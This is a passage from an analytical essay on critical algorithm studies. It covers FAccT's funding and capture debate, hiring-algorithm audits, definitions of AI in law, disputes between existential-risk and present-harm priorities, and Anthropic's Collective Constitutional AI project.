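Young and colleagues had criticized the auditors for treating a contested idea of fairness as settled, and that idea now looks even less settled. But the attack on the ratio also suggests that measurable rules can put pressure on employers, since officials would have little reason to abolish a ratio that had no effect.

### Agonism and critical algorithm studies

Young and colleagues want FAccT to change in three ways, the first of which concerns funding. They consider disclosure by individual authors too weak, because researchers often don't know who funds their department. They propose a public registry that would track funding by laboratory, department and institution over time.

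They also want many more activists and advocates at the conference, perhaps a majority, and suggest paid focus groups to learn what would make attendance worthwhile for them. One of their models is a 2022 conference on social media influencers in South Asia and Africa, where academics joined a programme built around practitioners. Gulalai Ismail, a Pashtun human rights activist, told the audience about two effects of social media that a fairness ratio would not have captured. A campaign had helped to secure her release after she disappeared in Pakistan, and a video of girls dancing, spread by the same kind of system, had made the girls targets for murder.

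The last proposal draws on agonism, a theory from the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe. She argues that democracy needs open conflict between opposed groups, and that apparent consensus hides the exclusion of some of them. Young and colleagues argue that FAccT creates this kind of apparent consensus when it publishes company-funded audits and critical research side by side, with the same authority. They would add formal debates to FAccT's programme and move CRAFT, its workshops for critics and activists, into the main conference.

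Agonism fits awkwardly with the charge of capture. If a healthy field needs open conflict, companies should take part as opponents, and a debate between Wilson and Krafft would be better than two papers a year apart. Young and colleagues also ask the conference to follow the lead of the most marginalised people, but agonism doesn't entitle any group to win. It is better suited to the disagreements within communities that Krafft's team met in Seattle, because it doesn't require organisers to pretend that everyone wants the same thing.

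FAccT also accepted this attack on itself, which counts against the claim that it "forecloses critique". Young and colleagues could reply that academic criticism makes the university look more legitimate, a view for which they cite Stefano Harney and Fred Moten. That may be true, but if acceptance and rejection are both signs of capture, no decision by the conference could be evidence against the theory.

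The paper belongs to critical algorithm studies, a field whose researchers treat algorithms as social and political arrangements and ask whom they serve. Young and colleagues cite Anna Lauren Hoffmann, who argues that narrow definitions of fairness can hide injustice and help reproduce it. They also draw on Daniel Greene, Hoffmann and Luke Stark, who worry that companies listen to their critics but turn the criticism into a technical problem that their own experts can solve. They cite Sasha Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice* when they ask for more accountability from those who make and adopt technology. In *Race After Technology*, which they do not cite, Ruha Benjamin makes a related argument that tools can reproduce racial inequality while seeming more objective than the people they replace.

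In a study of 75 technologists that builds on the 2022 paper, Widder found that people took ethics work more seriously when it was presented as quantitative, and often dismissed concerns based on personal experience. Many interviewees regarded even model cards as a chore, and one engineer, the only woman on her team, ended up doing most of the ethics paperwork. Interviews like these can show how people come to favor measurement over personal testimony, but they can't establish how often this happens.

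Krafft stands out in this field mainly for making something that people can use in local politics. Most of Krafft's theory comes from others. An advocate who doubts a fairness metric after reading Hoffmann can use the Seattle toolkit to raise those doubts with an official at a hearing.

### Changes at FAccT

FAccT has moved furthest on disclosure. In December 2021 Krafft and 18 others wrote to its executive committee about missing funding disclosures and about audits that companies had sponsored and co-written. In 2022 the conference began to attach more detailed funding statements to individual papers, with an optional section on the part a funder or employer played at each stage of the research. The letter may have helped, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it did. Readers of the Pymetrics audit would have learned little from such a statement that Wilson and colleagues had not already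 disclosed, and the statements fall well short of a registry.

Progress on the other proposals is harder to see. By 2025 the programme had a "community keynote", but CRAFT was still a separate track. That year Dudy, Simson and Long (2026), in *Taking Stock at FAccT*, invited the conference's community to write short statements about its future and vote on them online. Thirty-four percent agreed that FAccT should refuse sponsorship from big corporations, and 43 percent disagreed. Yet at the 2025 town hall, a speaker who raised concerns about corporate funding had received a standing ovation. This resembles the pattern Mouffe describes, in which apparent consensus hides disagreement, although here the apparent consensus favoured the critics and the defenders of sponsorship had kept quiet.

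The split may exist partly because sponsorship helps people attend. About 72 percent of voters rejected a proposal to rely less on sponsors by ending financial support for attendees. Activists from small organisations are among those most likely to need that support, so Krafft's aims of reducing company influence and including more activists could conflict unless the money comes from elsewhere.

Only 128 people took part, all of them volunteers, so the percentages are a rough guide. A statement supported by 72 percent called for both scrutiny of corporate papers and more attention to people outside the United States and Europe, so voters may have been endorsing either half. Dudy and colleagues shared a draft report with the conference's leaders but could not promise participants that anyone would act on it.

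### From funding to market power

Companies never allow some studies, and disclosing who paid for a study does not change that. Bommasani and colleagues discuss this problem in 2026, along with the market power of the few firms that screen applicants for many employers.

They found 42 Pymetrics models in use at more than one employer, so an applicant rejected by one company could get the same score at the next. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were not recommended for any, more than chance would predict. In a study of 108 large US employers that did not all depend on one vendor, the pattern of rejections was what chance would predict. Every employer could satisfy the four-fifths rule while they all rejected the same people, and an audit of a single model would not reveal this.

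Compulsory audits have not solved the problem either. New York City passed a law on automated hiring tools in 2021, but Bommasani and colleagues note that employers have discretion over whether it covers them. The city's guidance also appears to let auditors combine data from different employers, which would hide the gaps between positions that they found at Pymetrics. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* argues that audits need clear standards and a regulator to enforce them.

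Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to consider requiring hiring companies to give researchers access to data, as the European Union already does with very large online platforms. They fear that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily. Mandatory access is a stronger remedy than a funding registry, because a company could no longer avoid scrutiny by refusing to cooperate. But they address their proposals to regulators, auditors and legislators, and none would give job applicants a say in what researchers investigate. Under Krafft's approach, applicants and the groups that represent them would help to choose the questions before anyone asked for the data.

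## The dispute over future AI and present harms

A law that gives researchers access to hiring data, or requires a police department to report on its software, covers only the systems that fit the law's definitions. Seattle officials had failed to recognise that licence plate readers rely on AI. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) looked for a similar problem in policy documents from around the world. They found that these documents often define AI by comparing it with people. They argued that such definitions fit hypothetical future machines better than software already in use, so regulators who rely on them may neglect present harms.

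AI safety is the field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Many of its researchers prioritize existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Krafft and colleagues mention this risk briefly, as something that "some believe".

### How researchers and policy documents define AI

Krafft and colleagues sorted definitions of AI with a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. The scheme classifies definitions by whether they concern how a system thinks or how it behaves, and by whether they compare it with humans or with an ideal, such as correct reasoning or success at a task. A chess program that copied how grandmasters think would meet a human-thinking definition, while one that won by searching millions of positions would meet an ideal-behaviour definition, even if its moves looked strange.

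In May 2019 they asked 98 AI researchers, recruited through mailing lists, whether six technologies relied on AI. Eighty percent agreed that plate readers did, and 74 percent said the same of software that compares a suspect's picture with jail booking photos. Only 60 percent counted the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and nobody counted binoculars. Eighteen of the researchers also wrote their own definitions, and 72 percent of these described an ideal. That July, 86 researchers chose among four ready-made definitions, one of each type, and 65 percent preferred one that described an ideal.

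Krafft and colleagues could not easily survey policymakers, so they read 40 policy documents by governments, companies and non-profit groups. Fifty-seven percent of the definitions they found compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

In the first survey, 83 percent of researchers agreed that oppression and discrimination were relevant to AI research and development, and 82 percent agreed that economic inequality was, but only 42 percent agreed that existential threats were.

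### From wording to neglect

The finding about researchers is fairly well supported. Eighteen written definitions is a very small sample, and the two people who sorted them initially agreed on only 56 percent. But researchers who were asked directly in the second survey gave much the same answer. The longer version of the paper, *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), reports similar preferences among researchers recruited through social media and colleagues.

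The claim that humanlike definitions of AI lead to neglect of deployed systems is much weaker, because Krafft and colleagues did not measure this effect. They could have checked whether documents with humanlike definitions gave more space to future systems than the others did. They also had no evidence, even from Seattle, that a regulator had ignored a deployed system because AI was being compared to humans.

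A definition of AI that compares machines with humans can still cover present technology. One definition in the sample, from the Alan Turing Institute, describes making computers do things that "require intelligence when done by humans", which arguably includes reading a number plate. In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a legal handbook, Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) discuss a 2018 US defence law that defines AI to include systems designed to think or act like a human. The law also lists four other kinds of AI, and they consider it broad enough to capture nearly any intelligent system.

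The figures on issues are weaker evidence of priorities than they appear, since a researcher can think a problem relevant without thinking it urgent. Krafft and colleagues also checked 172 tweets about AI and found 8 on existential risk, 7 on oppression and discrimination, and 6 on economic inequality. The sample is tiny, but it gives no sign that discussion of future risks was displacing discussion of present harms.

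The remedy Krafft and colleagues proposed doesn't depend on this weak step. They wanted a policy-facing definition that lets officials and the public tell which systems a rule covers. It should include current and future applications, make sense to non-experts, and allow agencies to set up reporting and oversight. Their example was the 2019 definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives", which includes a plate reader. They also liked that it reminds readers that an AI system's goals come from people.

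### The OECD definition becomes law

The US Congress put a close version of the OECD's wording into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. In November 2023, the OECD's members revised the definition and removed the phrase about human-defined objectives. Under the revised definition, an AI system has "explicit or implicit objectives" and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, which include content such as text and images. The OECD gave ChatGPT as an example of a system with implicit objectives, since it acquires them partly by imitating human writing and partly from human feedback.

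Margaret Mitchell objects in the handbook that the revision hides the people who build AI. She also thinks that "infers" encourages readers to imagine a machine that thinks. The OECD says in a separate memorandum that an AI system's objectives can always be traced back to a human. The memorandum answers Mitchell on the facts, but a resident who reads only the statute won't see that answer.

Colorado and the European Union adopted the revised wording with small changes. The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose, and its definition has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) then excluded some simpler software, including ordinary spreadsheets, systems that only follow rules written by people, and some uses of logistic regression, an old statistical method for estimating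 the chance of an outcome from several factors. The Seattle toolkit's flowchart, by contrast, includes some uses of Excel. The guidelines suggest that many years of established use may be a sign that a system does only basic data processing.

Suppose a court uses a score that adds two points for a missed hearing and one point for being under 25. A defendant with three points could be refused bail whether an official chose the points or a program used logistic regression to fit them to thousands of old cases. If an official chose them, the score falls outside the definition. If a program fitted them, the score may fall inside it, but a vendor could use the guidelines to argue otherwise.

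The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that the definition of an AI system covers logistic regression when agencies use it for decisions about people, such as who gets welfare benefits, and that a method's age shouldn't matter. The guidelines it criticizes aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

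These gaps appeared in a definition based on function, the kind Krafft and colleagues preferred. A definition based on a system's role in a decision would serve their purpose better. Canada's directive on automated decision-making, which the handbook quotes, covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers" and names both rules-based systems and regression. It would cover the bail score no matter how the points were chosen. Adams and colleagues add that definitions of this type needed no update when ChatGPT appeared, because they did not depend on a particular technology.

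### The case for preparing early

People who worry about existential risk argue that society must prepare for some disasters before they happen. A city can switch off a bad camera system and compensate the people it harmed, but nobody could undo human extinction. *Big bang, low bar* defends the underlying principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it must be before we can safely ignore it. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people, for example, amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

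But nobody knows whether the chance is 1 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concedes that there is no objective probability, but argues that experts' estimates are high enough to deserve serious attention. I find this a persuasive reason to fund research and prepare safeguards, but a weaker reason to put present harms second, because a government can't use a very uncertain number to decide how to divide its budget.

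Part of the 2020 paper is also out of date. When Krafft and colleagues ran their surveys, programs that could discuss almost any subject, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision were hypothetical. Companies now sell such programs, and the handbook notes that developers increasingly design AI agents to work semi-independently. A regulator thinking about humanlike AI today may be thinking about a product its own staff use. This doesn't show that extinction is likely, but it is no longer reasonable to set the subject aside on the grounds that humanlike AI is hypothetical.

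Newer surveys give a more complicated picture of researchers' views than the figure of 42 percent. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave outcomes as bad as human extinction at least a 10 percent chance. More than half also thought misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, one participant, Tim van Erven, regretted taking part because the survey never specified how extinction would happen.

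In mid-2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues instead asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and only 3 percent named existential risk (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). The two surveys are compatible, since a person can take extinction seriously and still worry more about fraud.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 percent figure for existential risk as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks. But the answers were so varied that no worry got more than about 11 percent, and bias got 4.5 percent. Bias, privacy, inequality and the concentration of power, which are close to Krafft's worries, come to about 16 percent together. Existential risk comes to about 7 percent when combined with worries about keeping AI aligned with human values and under control. These totals are rough because some answers were counted in more than one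 category. Only about 4 percent of the researchers invited are in the results, and they answered before today's most capable systems existed.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". Their complaint resembles the 2020 paper's, but it concerns public debate as well as regulation, so part of it is easier to test.

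In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others saw items about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. The items about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, but did not consistently lower their concern about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

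In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

This is good evidence that worry about one danger doesn't automatically reduce a reader's worry about another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and calls the distraction claim simply untrue. That is too strong, because the participants saw a few headlines once and had no budget to divide, whereas Krafft and colleagues were concerned with regulators, who have limited staff and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effect on funding and regulatory attention as an open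 question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers policy as well as opinion and finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, partly because policymakers have not ignored current harms.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind at the centre of most fears about catastrophe, began to apply in August 2025. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits, will not apply until December 2027, because lawmakers postponed them in mid-2026. People who depend on benefits will therefore wait longer for protection, which resembles the neglect that Krafft and colleagues feared. But there is no sign that talk of extinction caused the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, attributes it to practical problems, including technical standards that were not ready.

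Campaigners who fear catastrophe may have practical reasons to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They report that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships or mental health.

### Who decides which risks matter

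Krafft's papers with Young and Katell do not discuss alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Any comparison with that research is therefore an interpretation of views they formed about city governments and hiring tools.

The two approaches differ most over who has the authority to define a risk. Krafft starts by asking people who live under a system what it does to them, but they can't report from experience on a disaster that hasn't happened. AI safety researchers often rely on specialists to estimate dangers that nobody has experienced, and a forecaster asked for the probability of extinction has no reason to mention the driver whom police stopped by mistake.

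The public would probably put present harms first, since participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated them as more likely than existential ones. But the public's priorities may also differ from Krafft's. When O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers' answers with a British public survey, both groups chose the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Discrimination was not among them. Agreement about which harms are most worrying also doesn't settle who should choose the remedy, and Krafft would have affected communities lead that choice.

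People on both sides distrust companies that assess their own products. Outside evaluators who test advanced models for dangerous abilities usually need the developer's permission, just as Wilson's team needed permission from Pymetrics. A legal right of access for independent researchers would help those who study discrimination and those who study loss of control. They could campaign for it together without agreeing on which danger is worse.

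### Public input into a model's behaviour

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for how a language model should behave. The project, Collective Constitutional AI, was based on Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI. In this method, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution, and the developer trains it further on the results. Participants proposed principles on an online platform and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers turned those with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it. This model showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles in a test covering nine kinds of social bias, and it did about as well in language and mathematics.

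This went further than Seattle's hearings in that the public's proposals directly changed how a model was built, but I think it still falls well short of Krafft's standard. Anthropic chose the question, the researchers edited the answers, and the company decided what to release. Participants could suggest how a chatbot should treat people, but they had no say in whether a police department or a welfare office should use one.

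Choosing participants to mirror the country is also a problem, because the sample will include few members of any small group, however much the system affects them. A group that makes up 1 percent of Americans would supply about ten of 1,000 participants. A process that looks for broad agreement could discard a demand that only those ten supported, producing the kind of apparent consensus that Mouffe warns about.

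A project closer to Krafft's approach might begin with asylum seekers whose applications an agency wants a chatbot to summarise. It would pay them and their advocates to decide what to test and whether the agency should use a chatbot at all. The agency would have to agree in advance to accept a refusal, which Seattle's ordinance never required of the council.
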